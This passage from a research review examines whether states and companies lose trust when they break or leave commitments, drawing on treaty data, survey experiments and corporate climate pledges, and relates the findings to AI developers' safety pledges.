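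To Schmidt's knowledge, this was the first statistical evidence that leaving a commitment in one area damages cooperation in another. It counts against the view that the damage always stays within one issue, but the evidence is weaker than for the overall result. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the finding for "economic and security" treaties is mostly about economic ones. The UN's subject labels also overlap, and the spillover became less pronounced when Schmidt dropped treaties with labels from both groups. Because the analysis groups economic and security treaties together, it cannot show whether leaving a trade agreement harms cooperation on defence.

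A joint limit on AI development would probably belong with the direct-cost treaties, because a developer that kept to the limit after a rival abandoned it could lose customers and its technical lead within months.

Exits that attracted more attention also did more damage. Schmidt used four rough measures of attention, since no single one captures it. The damage was greater when the leaver was a major power, when the treaty had many members, when it was deposited with the UN Secretary-General, who handles only major agreements open to all states, and when it was the founding charter of an international organization. Powerful states were therefore not exempt, which counts against the view that partners consider only power and interests.

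### France and NATO in 1966

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's status of forces agreement, which governs allied troops stationed in one another's countries. The decision surprised nobody, because de Gaulle had wanted to leave for years and NATO had begun preparing in 1965. If partners react only to new information about a state's reliability, they should have reacted mildly to this exit.

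The allies were furious all the same. When de Gaulle told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked, "Does that include the dead Americans in military cemeteries as well?" President Lyndon Johnson had ordered his officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but senior American and West German officials pressed for greater concessions in the negotiations that followed to punish France, even though this endangered military cooperation on the front line of the Cold War.

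Countries outside NATO took France's exit calmly. Schmidt searched The Japan Times for March and April 1966 and found 46 articles mentioning both France and NATO, 20 of them on the front page, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. The Soviet Union saw an opportunity, and its ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Because Moscow welcomed the exit, its reaction fits Mercer's theory as well as it fits Schmidt's.

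In later negotiations, the allies made progress partly by working around France. Britain used the crisis to revive its application to join the European Economic Community. The United States used France's isolation within the Community to push through the Kennedy Round of trade talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and others also concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without France, which did not join until 1992. France lost influence over agreements that went ahead anyway, and a count of ratifications measures that loss poorly.

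NATO members joined fewer treaties with France from 1966 until de Gaulle's death in 1970, but by 1972 they were joining as many as before. They seem to have blamed de Gaulle rather than France. Schmidt considered the recovery a possible anomaly, because a change of leader made little difference across the full set of exits.

### What the register leaves out, and the Iran deal

The treaty register doesn't reliably record several kinds of broken commitment. It doesn't show that a state has left a treaty if the state stops complying without giving notice. Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties, because the register usually doesn't show which side ended them, and informal agreements, because nobody can observe precisely when states enter and leave them. The register also doesn't give reasons for leaving, so a state that leaves a defunct regional body counts the same as one that abandons an important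 agreement during a crisis. Schmidt expected these gaps to make the measured effect smaller than the true one, since the data include many exits that nobody minded and omit some of the most controversial.

Scholars usually measure what a state loses by breaking international law by counting the future treaties from which it is excluded. In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, Blandford (2011) argued that this count misses other responses, since states may also form alliances against the offender, build up their arms or withdraw informal cooperation.

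The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran falls outside the data because it was a political deal, not a treaty. In that respect it resembles the AI pledges more than anything in the register does. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement.

The first reactions followed Schmidt's pattern. The remaining parties expressed disappointment that the United States had not met its obligations and reaffirmed their own. Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the deal became hard to continue. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it. His remark is also consistent with a theory of reputation, since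 the exit was expected.

Iran's distrust after the American exit in 2018 had a considerable effect on the terms it asked for, but little effect on whom it negotiated with. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that no future president would leave again. American officials answered that they could not bind a successor. The talks failed, partly over other disputes, including one about unexplained traces of uranium at Iranian sites. In 2025 Iran still entered talks with the administration of President Trump, who had left the deal in his first term, because it needed relief from sanctions that only the United States could lift.

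### Why investors react when outside states do not

Leaving an international organization usually attracts more attention than leaving an ordinary treaty. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase. The count covers only formal organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat, so it excludes the Paris climate agreement and all but six of the 66 bodies that the United States said in January 2026 it would leave.

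In their chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that after countries withdrew from international organizations, analysts considered them a greater political risk and investors had less confidence in them. Other states became less likely to sign treaties with them, which agrees with Schmidt's result. They were also less likely to win a non-permanent seat on the UN Security Council. However, countries that left economic organizations suffered only limited material losses on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had expected this, partly because states tend to leave when doing so does them little harm and partly because they can often find substitutes for what they give up.

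The reactions of analysts and investors are hard to reconcile with Schmidt's finding that outsiders do not care about a state's exit. Analysts and investors are outsiders too, so they learned about the exit second-hand, yet they still lowered their assessment of the country.

The two studies may have reached different results partly because they measured different things. A risk rating is an opinion, and an analyst can easily lower it slightly. Ratifying a treaty is a yes-or-no decision, and the reliability of the state that left is only a minor consideration in it. The same small loss of trust could therefore lower the rating without changing whether a government ratifies.

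Investors also have more at stake in the leaver's future policies. *Revisiting Reputation* and similar studies examine what past conduct reveals about a state, but membership of an organization can also restrict what a government can do. *Membership has its Privileges* (2015), which used data from 1971 to 2012, found that belonging to international organizations increased the foreign direct investment a country received. It suggests this is because membership can stop a country from adopting policies that hurt investors. If so, leaving removes a protection, and investors would have reason to worry even if their opinion of the government's character had not changed. The government would then have lost credibility without losing reputation.

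The circumstances of an exit might also explain some of the downgrades. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' or their power was declining. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States after it suspended them over military coups. Any investor who marked down those countries was probably reacting more to the coups than to the withdrawals.

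The Security Council result is the best hint that other governments also notice when a state leaves an organization. The whole UN General Assembly elects the Council's non-permanent members, so the voters usually include states that never belonged to the organization. But when a country leaves a nearly universal body such as the World Health Organization, almost all the voters are members of that body. The result does not overturn Schmidt's finding because it does not separate the votes of members from those of outsiders.

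### Leaving as a way to bargain

About half of the states that withdrew from an organization later rejoined it. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

States made two-thirds of withdrawals because they wanted to negotiate change, according to *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a Good Authority guide by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A dissatisfied member first tries to get its way by voting, lobbying or withholding money. If that fails, it leaves or threatens to leave. About 90% of threats never lead to an exit. In 2018, for example, the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail.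 It obtained lower costs for itself and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

Partners who see an exit as a bargaining move learn something about what the departing state wants and perhaps less about whether it keeps its word. That may help explain why so many organizations readmit states that left. Readmission doesn't show that they trust those states as much as before, because an organization may want a returning state's money and influence whatever it thinks of that state's record, as in Brewster's climate example.

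For an agreement about AI, how the remaining members respond to an exit matters as much as the exit itself. Most exits from organizations were isolated, but departures by powerful states made others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed by 2017. Even so, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that withdrawals in general did not bring an organization to an end, although the departure of a founding member could hasten it. Exits by economically powerful states seemed to help organizations survive, often because the organization reformed or the state came back. A joint limit on AI would have far fewer parties than most of these organizations, so if one of three or four leading developers left, the others would have much less reason to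 continue.

### States that broke their alliances

Studies of alliances come closer to measuring what states lose by breaking commitments, because they look at states that violated promises to their allies. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, noted that earlier research on reputation had concentrated on crises and found little support for its effects. Gibler instead examined whether alliance violations during a leader's time in office affected the chance of forming later alliances. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, agreed that Gibler had shown that reputation plays a role, but criticized the models for not considering how power and democracy might alter its influence.

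Crescenzi, Kathman, Kleinberg and colleagues (2012) found in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* that, from 1816 to 2000, a record of keeping agreements raised a state's chance of joining later alliances. In their theory, a government considering an ally looks at how that state treated others, especially those with foreign policies similar to the government's own.

This is evidence that states learn from other states' experiences, which Schmidt's outsiders apparently did not do. The stakes may explain the difference. An alliance often has only a few members, and a state that relies on an unreliable ally could lose a war, so it has good reason to investigate. The outsiders in the two studies also differ. Schmidt matched outsiders to members on trade, power and democracy, but did not single out those whose foreign policies resembled the members'. If only these states draw lessons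 from an exit, an average over all outsiders could hide their reaction. Finally, nearly all of Schmidt's cases were lawful exits rather than breaches, as alliance violations are.

LeVeck and Narang (2017) argued in *How International Reputation Matters* that a past violation is a useful signal only when it distinguishes reliable states from unreliable ones. Guzman's theory implies the same.

In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck cite four earlier studies that found states forming alliances with unreliable partners, even though doubts about an alliance could make it less likely to deter attack. A bad record therefore appears to make it harder for a state to find allies, but not impossible.

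### Whether exit clauses make states more willing to sign

Helfer and others expected withdrawal clauses to attract members. Such a clause can also protect the states that stay if it requires long notice, because no state can then leave suddenly to exploit the others' restraint.

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, using signatures from 2004 to 2014. They chose environmental agreements because the temptation to free-ride is unusually strong when a state enjoys cleaner air or a more stable climate whether or not it has signed. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, although few such agreements existed.

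The more agreements with a particular type of withdrawal clause a state had signed, the more likely it also was to sign another with the same type. Peacock and colleagues suggested that the same experts advise a government on many treaties, and that these experts either want to vindicate their earlier advice or like what they know. They could not distinguish the two motives. They thought it less likely that states were avoiding the burden of unfamiliar rules, because a 24-month notice period is little harder to accept than a 12-month one.

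The study covers only whether states sign an agreement, and those that sign don't always keep it. But the finding on notice is relevant to AI because developers are also tempted to free-ride, as each would gain if the others slowed down and it did not. Peacock and colleagues noted that shorter notice may suit areas where free-riding is less of a problem, because it gives states more flexibility.

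Most international organizations require six months to a year of notice before a member leaves, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advised the remaining members to use that time to negotiate rather than treat the departure as settled. Anthropic's rivals get no such notice when the company changes its safety policy. Six months of notice would help them more than a statement of reasons published on the day of the change. But AI moves fast, and a developer that had secretly prepared to leave could gain a lot on its rivals in the six months after they stopped relying on the agreement.

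## Survey experiments on broken agreements

A survey experiment, unlike a treaty record, can compare states that differ only in their past conduct. Researchers write two versions of a short scenario about a state, identical except for whether the state kept its last agreement, and randomly assign each respondent one version to read. With enough respondents, the two groups will be alike on average in their politics, knowledge and opinion of the state. If one group then has less faith in the state's next promise, the change in the scenario caused the difference.

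Survey experiments can vary a state's record while keeping its power and the terms of the agreement fixed, but researchers can't fully control what respondents infer from that record. Someone who learns that a state mistreated prisoners in breach of a treaty may conclude that it breaks its promises, that it is cruel, or that a threat has made it desperate.

### How far distrust spreads across issues

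Two surveys in late 2016 presented the same scenario, about a security treaty between the United States and South Korea, to the public in each country. In the American survey, 1,098 people read that South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that a monitoring body had confirmed South Korea's compliance, and others that South Korea had violated the treaty in its handling of captured North Korean special forces. Respondents then judged how likely South Korea was to keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in wartime. Those who had read about the violation put the likelihood 23.3 percentage points lower, even though the new treaty would also have a monitor with a record of catching violations.

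Other respondents who had read about the violation considered a different new treaty, either on prisoners again or on trade tariffs. Belief in South Korea was lowest for the treaty on prisoners, 4.7 points higher for the one on artefacts, and another 10.0 points higher for the one on tariffs.

Suppose that Americans would have trusted South Korea equally on all three subjects if it had kept its word. The violation then reduced belief in it by about 28 points on prisoners (23.3 + 4.7), 23 on artefacts and 13 on tariffs (23.3 − 10.0). On that assumption, the damage was about half as large on tariffs as on prisoners, which contradicts both the idea of a single reputation and the idea that damage stays within one issue. Schmidt found spillover in the treaty records too, mainly from economic treaties to those on human rights and the environment.

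The assumption of equal trust is untested, however, because no group read that South Korea had complied and then considered a treaty on tariffs or prisoners. Americans may expect an ally to keep a tariff deal regardless of how it treats prisoners. Respondents' written explanations give some support to the idea that distrust was weaker when the treaties were less closely related. Those who considered a treaty on a different subject tended to explain that the issues were separate, rather than that the new treaty would be easier to keep.

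Americans' views of South Korea are first-order beliefs, and South Koreans' perceptions of those views are second-order beliefs. Second-order beliefs matter because a government deciding whether to keep a promise can only guess how others will react.

In the other survey, 1,000 South Koreans read the same scenario and estimated how likely Americans would be to believe that South Korea would keep the new treaty. The violation lowered their estimate by 12.6 points. "We already lost their trust," one of them wrote. They expected Americans to be 5.9 points more trusting about artefacts than about prisoners. The 1.7-point difference between tariffs and artefacts could easily be chance.

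The study concluded that citizens may demand compliance because they fear reputational damage that would not occur. Its figures support the weaker claim that South Koreans misjudged how the damage would vary between subjects, though they may have been about right on its size outside the original subject. If South Koreans too would have expected equal trust on all three subjects, they expected a loss of between 11 and 14 points on tariffs, and the Americans' actual loss was about 13. Even this comparison is shaky, because the surveys were in different languages and used different kinds of sample.

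People on the offending side may also be too pessimistic in other settings. In paired experiments on apologies for war, Quek and colleagues found that Japanese respondents underestimated how willing Chinese respondents were to conciliate, although they also thought the apologies were more sincere than the Chinese respondents did. An AI company considering weakening a safety pledge must make a similar guess about its rivals and could be wrong in either direction.

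### The same act by a rival and by an ally

Because South Korea's violation involved mistreating prisoners, some of the lost trust may have come from moral disapproval. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, avoided this problem by keeping the state's conduct the same and changing only whether respondents heard about an earlier promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the country had previously committed to peace or military restraint, and that the build-up could be viewed as a breach.

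The information about China's earlier commitment lowered belief in its future promises by 0.40 on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who thought they would probably believe those promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant. This difference fits Mercer's idea that observers blame character for conduct they dislike, since Americans have more reason to welcome a Japanese build-up than a Chinese one.

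In this experiment, respondents learned of the promise and the alleged breach in the same sentence. The Japanese leader in the scenario justified the build-up by pointing to China but did not answer the accusation, although real governments usually do. In other experiments, Americans became less willing to punish an alleged violation of international law when the foreign government denied it or argued that the rule did not apply. A rebuttal from an international organization cancelled the effect of a denial but was less effective against the argument that the rule did not apply. A company that has rewritten its safety policy can make that argument easily, because the old text no longer binds it.

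Takei also measured reputation in four other ways: support for the build-up, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government and trust in the country's citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant fall. Respondents trusted both governments less and supported Japan's build-up less, but their willingness to work with either government did not clearly fall. China did not lose more than Japan on any of these measures.

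People can evidently doubt a government's promises and still want to deal with it. This may be why exits lowered countries' risk ratings but did not measurably change how often outside governments joined treaties with them.

### When a state reopens a deal

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, used a scenario closer to a revision than the South Korean one, which was about a breach. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising a president during a crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, threatens to act if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

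Respondents also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands. In one version China had kept the deal, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Those who read that China had kept the deal were more confident, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, that it would leave American forces alone once it got what it wanted. They were also about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

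Here the record affected what people wanted to do as well as what they believed, probably because conceding the islands only makes sense if China will then stop. Takei's respondents, by contrast, could distrust China and still see a use in working with it. A joint limit on AI development is more like the island crisis in this respect, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind.

Americans drew conclusions from China's treatment of Vietnam even though the United States was not a party to the deal. This is evidence that a state's former partners are not the only ones who learn from its conduct. China's treatment of Vietnam changed how far Americans believed its promises of restraint, but it had no detectable effect on whether they believed its threats.

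When China had military superiority in the region, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. If the same is true in AI, the leading developer will have more trouble than a weaker one convincing others that it will hold back, even if their records are equally good.

In the version of the scenario where China pressed for new terms, respondents also read that Vietnam was frustrated and that it doubted China would ever be satisfied. Takei objected that this version made China look more aggressive as well as less faithful to its agreements. The scenario therefore does not show how much credibility a party would lose by changing a commitment with its partners' consent or for reasons they accepted, which might be much less.

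### Broken promises and unpopular policies

A state's own public may also punish its leaders for breaking commitments. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support an audience cost, and many argue that it makes promises more credible abroad, because foreign governments know that the leader would lose support by breaking them. Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) found in *Backing Out or Backing In* that an American president lost support both for failing to carry out a threat and for entering a conflict after promising to stay out. The loss was larger for the unfulfilled threat. Takei noted that a later replication did not find the penalty for entering a conflict.

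But people who disapprove of a broken promise may just dislike the new policy. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, tried to separate these two reactions. About 3,500 Americans took a survey about a president who restricts imports of European metal brackets to protect jobs at an American manufacturer. Some read that the restrictions violated trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Approval of the president was 68.8% among those who read no argument against the restrictions and 58.0% among those who read about the violation.

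The effect seemed to depend on what respondents thought about trade:

| View on international trade | Approval with no opposing argument | Approval when told of the violation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |

The falls among people with an opinion could be due to chance. The fall among those without one narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chaudoin concluded that a broken agreement mainly sways people who have no strong view of the policy itself.

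The table alone is weak support for this. Based on a calculation from the reported significance levels, the difference between the 14-point and 5-point falls could easily be due to chance. The respondents with no opinion were also easily swayed in general. A vague warning of "adverse consequences" lowered their approval by 7.6 points, and the survey could not reliably distinguish this effect from that of the broken agreement.

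A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it shaped respondents' views on trade instead of only measuring them. Some respondents first answered questions that linked trade to unemployment. News of the violation lowered approval by 2.4 points among them, compared with about 10 points among those who had not answered the questions.

Chaudoin also tested why people object to breaking an agreement. About 500 respondents read either no objection or one of three: that the United States would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that the World Trade Organization would rule the restrictions illegal. Each objection lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the drop for the first could have been due to chance. The sample is too small to rank such similar effects with confidence, but the results suggest that fear of retaliation may contribute as much as concern for the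 country's reputation to public disapproval of a broken agreement.

### Officials and the promises they might not keep

The experiments above all used members of the public, but *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) surveyed 95 members of the American policy elite, with an average of 22 years' experience. They included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, senior officials, business executives and staff of advocacy groups.

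The 95 respondents read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to sign it. They then learned of a 50% chance that their own country would be unable to meet its obligations, and answered again. Before the warning, 61 put their chance of signing above 60%. Afterwards, 36 did. On average, their answers fell by 0.74 on a five-point scale, or about 15 percentage points.

In one version the agreement promptly took benefits away from any country that broke the rules, while in the other it had no formal punishment. The warning reduced willingness to sign by only 3 points more when there was a punishment, a difference that could be chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggested that officials were worried about lost reputation or informal retaliation. More patient respondents also reacted more strongly, which makes sense if the consequences they feared lay years ahead. (The survey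 measured patience by offering a choice between $100 within a month and a larger sum within two.)

Other explanations remain possible. Every respondent received the warning, so the survey can't show how they would have answered without it. The warning also came with a reminder that failing to comply could damage the country's credibility, which may have prompted the concern the survey was meant to detect. An official who didn't care about reputation might still see little point in signing an agreement with an even chance of failing. And with only 95 respondents, the survey could have missed a moderate effect of formal punishment.

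The results are still useful evidence about second-order beliefs, because experienced officials acted as if breaking a promise would harm them even when nobody could punish them for it. But they don't show how those officials would treat a foreign partner that had broken its word. Both questions matter to AI developers, who must decide whether to make promises that competition could later force them to drop and whether to rely on rivals that have already dropped some.

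### Leaders and countries

When a government breaks a commitment, observers may blame the leader, the country or both. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argued that observers should attach the most blame to whoever had the most influence over the decision. Their experiments tested reputations for resolve, so they are only indirect evidence about promise-keeping.

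In August 2014, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries and estimated the chance that one of them would stand firm. They put it at about 80% if the country had stood firm in past disputes and at 35% if it had backed down. Much of this effect remained when the leader had changed. When leaders had complete control over foreign policy, past conduct shifted estimates by 51 points if the same leader had been in charge at the time and by 28 points if a different leader had. When leaders had very little influence, having the same leader in charge added less, about 16 points.

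The pattern was similar in a more detailed scenario about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Past conduct had a larger effect when the same leader was still in charge, by 11 points if that leader was influential and 5 points if not.

The experiments help answer Brewster's question about whose reputation a broken commitment damages. They suggest that a new government inherits much of its predecessor's record, which agrees with Schmidt's finding that a change of leader did little to reduce the effect of leaving a treaty.

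### From survey respondents to negotiators

The experiments are better evidence that a broken promise lowers trust than of how much it lowers it. Respondents answer moments after reading about one past act, while a negotiator considers a partner's whole record along with other news. Renshon and colleagues made the same point about their own results. Past conduct shifted estimates by 45 points in the bare scenario but by 34 in the detailed one about Iran, and an actual negotiation has far more detail than either.

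It is less clear that expertise would weaken negotiators' reactions. Cebul and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In that group, China's record had about a 25% larger effect on belief in its assurances and about a 50% larger effect on willingness to resist. These estimates are imprecise, and graduates over 40 may differ from diplomats, but the results show no sign that better-educated people ignore a state's record. Renshon and colleagues expected officials to be more careful than the public in deciding whom to blame, but allowed that officials' greater knowledge might leave less room for such inferences.

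The public's answers matter directly if voters can punish a leader or block a treaty. This influence may be modest even for governments. Researchers who studied crises since 1945 found hardly any evidence that fear of public punishment had shaped events, partly because leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them. A company has no voters, and its employees and customers have other reasons to stay or leave.

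A survey respondent can only accept or doubt a promise as written, but a negotiator who doubts it can ask for different terms, such as inspections, smaller steps or a guarantee, as Iran did after the United States left the nuclear deal. A loss of trust that looks large in a survey may therefore lead to a more demanding agreement rather than a refusal.

In all of these scenarios, only one party has a doubtful record. Negotiators of AI agreements may face several partners that have each weakened a pledge. A broken promise is then less useful for distinguishing between partners, and negotiators would have to look at what each company changed, when and why.

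## What happened to companies that dropped voluntary pledges outside AI

A company's record can affect negotiations only if somebody has kept track of it. States deposit their treaties in a public register, but there is no such register for companies' voluntary pledges. Climate pledges are the best place to check whether companies outside AI lost anything by dropping a pledge, because thousands of companies have made them and anyone with the data can compare a company's emissions with its promise.

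### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The sample included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

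Companies reported their own progress. Jiang and colleagues counted a target as missed if the company's final report showed that the company had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on the target before its end date without having met it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
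|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The companies in the last row still answered CDP's survey but left the target out. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others were probably hiding a failure. Where the target was an absolute amount, the researchers could calculate the result from disclosed emissions, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed it. If that share held for all 320, there were about 200 unreported failures, more than twice the number of reported ones. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

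Even the companies that reported a missed target to CDP rarely drew attention to it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three failures, all of which the companies had already admitted.

The press covered 89 companies' announcements of targets but only 51 companies' outcomes, nearly all of them successes. Most announcements went unreported, but failures got even less coverage, with the press reporting on fewer than 1% of the targets that companies missed or dropped.

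Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them had no significant fall in share price in the days around the news, no more shareholder proposals on the environment, no worse press and no lower environmental ratings. The researchers found little evidence that investors had reacted earlier, or had excused the failures because the targets were ambitious or the pandemic had interfered. The one exception was that companies missing easy targets got a lower environmental score from MSCI, a ratings agency.

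Announcing the targets, by contrast, had improved the companies' ratings and the tone of their press coverage. Many of these companies would look opportunistic under Helfer's test, because they got the credit at the start and kept it.

These results resemble Schmidt's finding that outside governments did not react when a state left a treaty. A company that sets an emissions target has no agreement with another party, so everyone who hears of a failure is an outsider. The study had only 88 reported failures, though, so it could have missed a modest penalty.

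The cases of FedEx and Kraft Heinz suggest that publicity makes a difference. Over roughly two weeks after news headlines reported their missed targets, FedEx's shares fell 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's 5.8%, adjusted for market movements. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. The shares may have fallen for other reasons. But if publicity does bring a penalty, and the press learns of failures only from companies that admit them, the penalty falls only on honest companies, which gives others a reason to keep quiet.

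Companies still change their climate targets quietly. Tatlow's *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026) describes how UBS disclosed on page 44 of a sustainability report that it had postponed a target by ten years. HSBC said on a web page that it had "revisited" its goal of reaching net zero in its own business, moving the date from 2030 to 2050. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* reports that American companies often leave a target out of their latest disclosures without explanation.

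### What share prices can and cannot measure

A company that drops a pledge can lose trust without its share price falling, because it also saves the money that keeping the pledge would have cost. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 2,417 announcements between 2006 and 2023 and found that shares fell by an average of 0.235% over five days. Shares fell further when the company had outside checks on its emissions data or a longer record of publishing it, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions intensity most. Investors apparently believed these pledges and expected them to be expensive.

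If so, dropping a pledge has two opposite effects on the share price, which could cancel out. Investors may trust the company less but also expect it to spend less. Investors lowered their assessment of states that left international organizations, perhaps because membership had restrained policies that would hurt investors. A climate pledge gives shareholders less protection of that kind.

Bauer (2026) found the opposite reaction among American public companies, whose shares rose when they announced climate pledges. Both studies found that pledges predicted real cuts in emissions, so the lack of penalties doesn't mean that companies ignore their promises. Some keep them for internal reasons. Among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, Jiang and colleagues found significant cuts only at those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals.

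The reaction was larger for companies with long disclosure records, whose past openness seems to have made a new promise more believable. This is the closest these studies come to showing that reputation affects credibility. None of them tested whether breaking one target made investors doubt the next.

### A pledge that members could keep on paper

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how companies can benefit from a pledge they keep in name only. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, created the programme in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%.

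Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own goals and assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside review required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

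In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox could test the programme because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. This showed whether a company ran its plants more cleanly than others making similar products.

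Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members kept about the same pace. King and Lenox suggested that membership had worked as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike and taking pressure off the bad ones.

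The evidence that members improved more slowly is inconclusive. The difference was no longer significant in a stricter analysis, which relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The data are better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

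King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety programme, which another scholar had judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear programme. The industry's institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. AI developers that tried to enforce a joint limit could face the same legal problem.

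In 2002, an industry representative said that the association behind Responsible Care had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to a federal report King cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, this research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The research seems to have helped change the rules for all the companies, even though it did not single any out.

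### Banks that left their climate alliance

Leaving an alliance is much harder to hide than missing a target. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021, grew to more than 138 banks with over 40% of the world's banking assets. Members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 or sooner. The six largest American banks left within about two months of Donald Trump's election win in November 2024, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). The alliance closed in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported.

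Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that banks' share prices did not change significantly when they left the alliance. Founding members' shares had fallen by about 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the pledge to cost the banks money, but later signings had no significant effect. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem attributed the lack of reaction to the alliance's declining credibility as it weakened its governance and members departed. Investors who no longer expected members to do much had little reason to react when one left.

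Hartanto and colleagues examined 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and also found that leaving the alliance had no average effect on a bank's share price. American banks that left tended to get a better reaction than others, perhaps because leaving reduced their political and legal risk. The banks that stayed did worse, and their shares fell on several of the dates when other banks left. Hartanto and colleagues think investors saw membership as a growing burden once the alliance was losing credibility.

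The alliance collapsed quickly, whereas international organizations usually survive withdrawals. One likely reason is that a bank gave up little by leaving, since it could set the same targets alone. An AI agreement that offered its members nothing except shared restraint would be similarly fragile. A parallel group for asset managers suspended its activities after BlackRock left in January 2025, then relaunched with more than 250 members and seven commitments instead of ten (ESG News, *Net Zero Asset Managers Relaunch With 250+ Members Amid U.S. Withdrawals*).

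### Customers who took their money elsewhere

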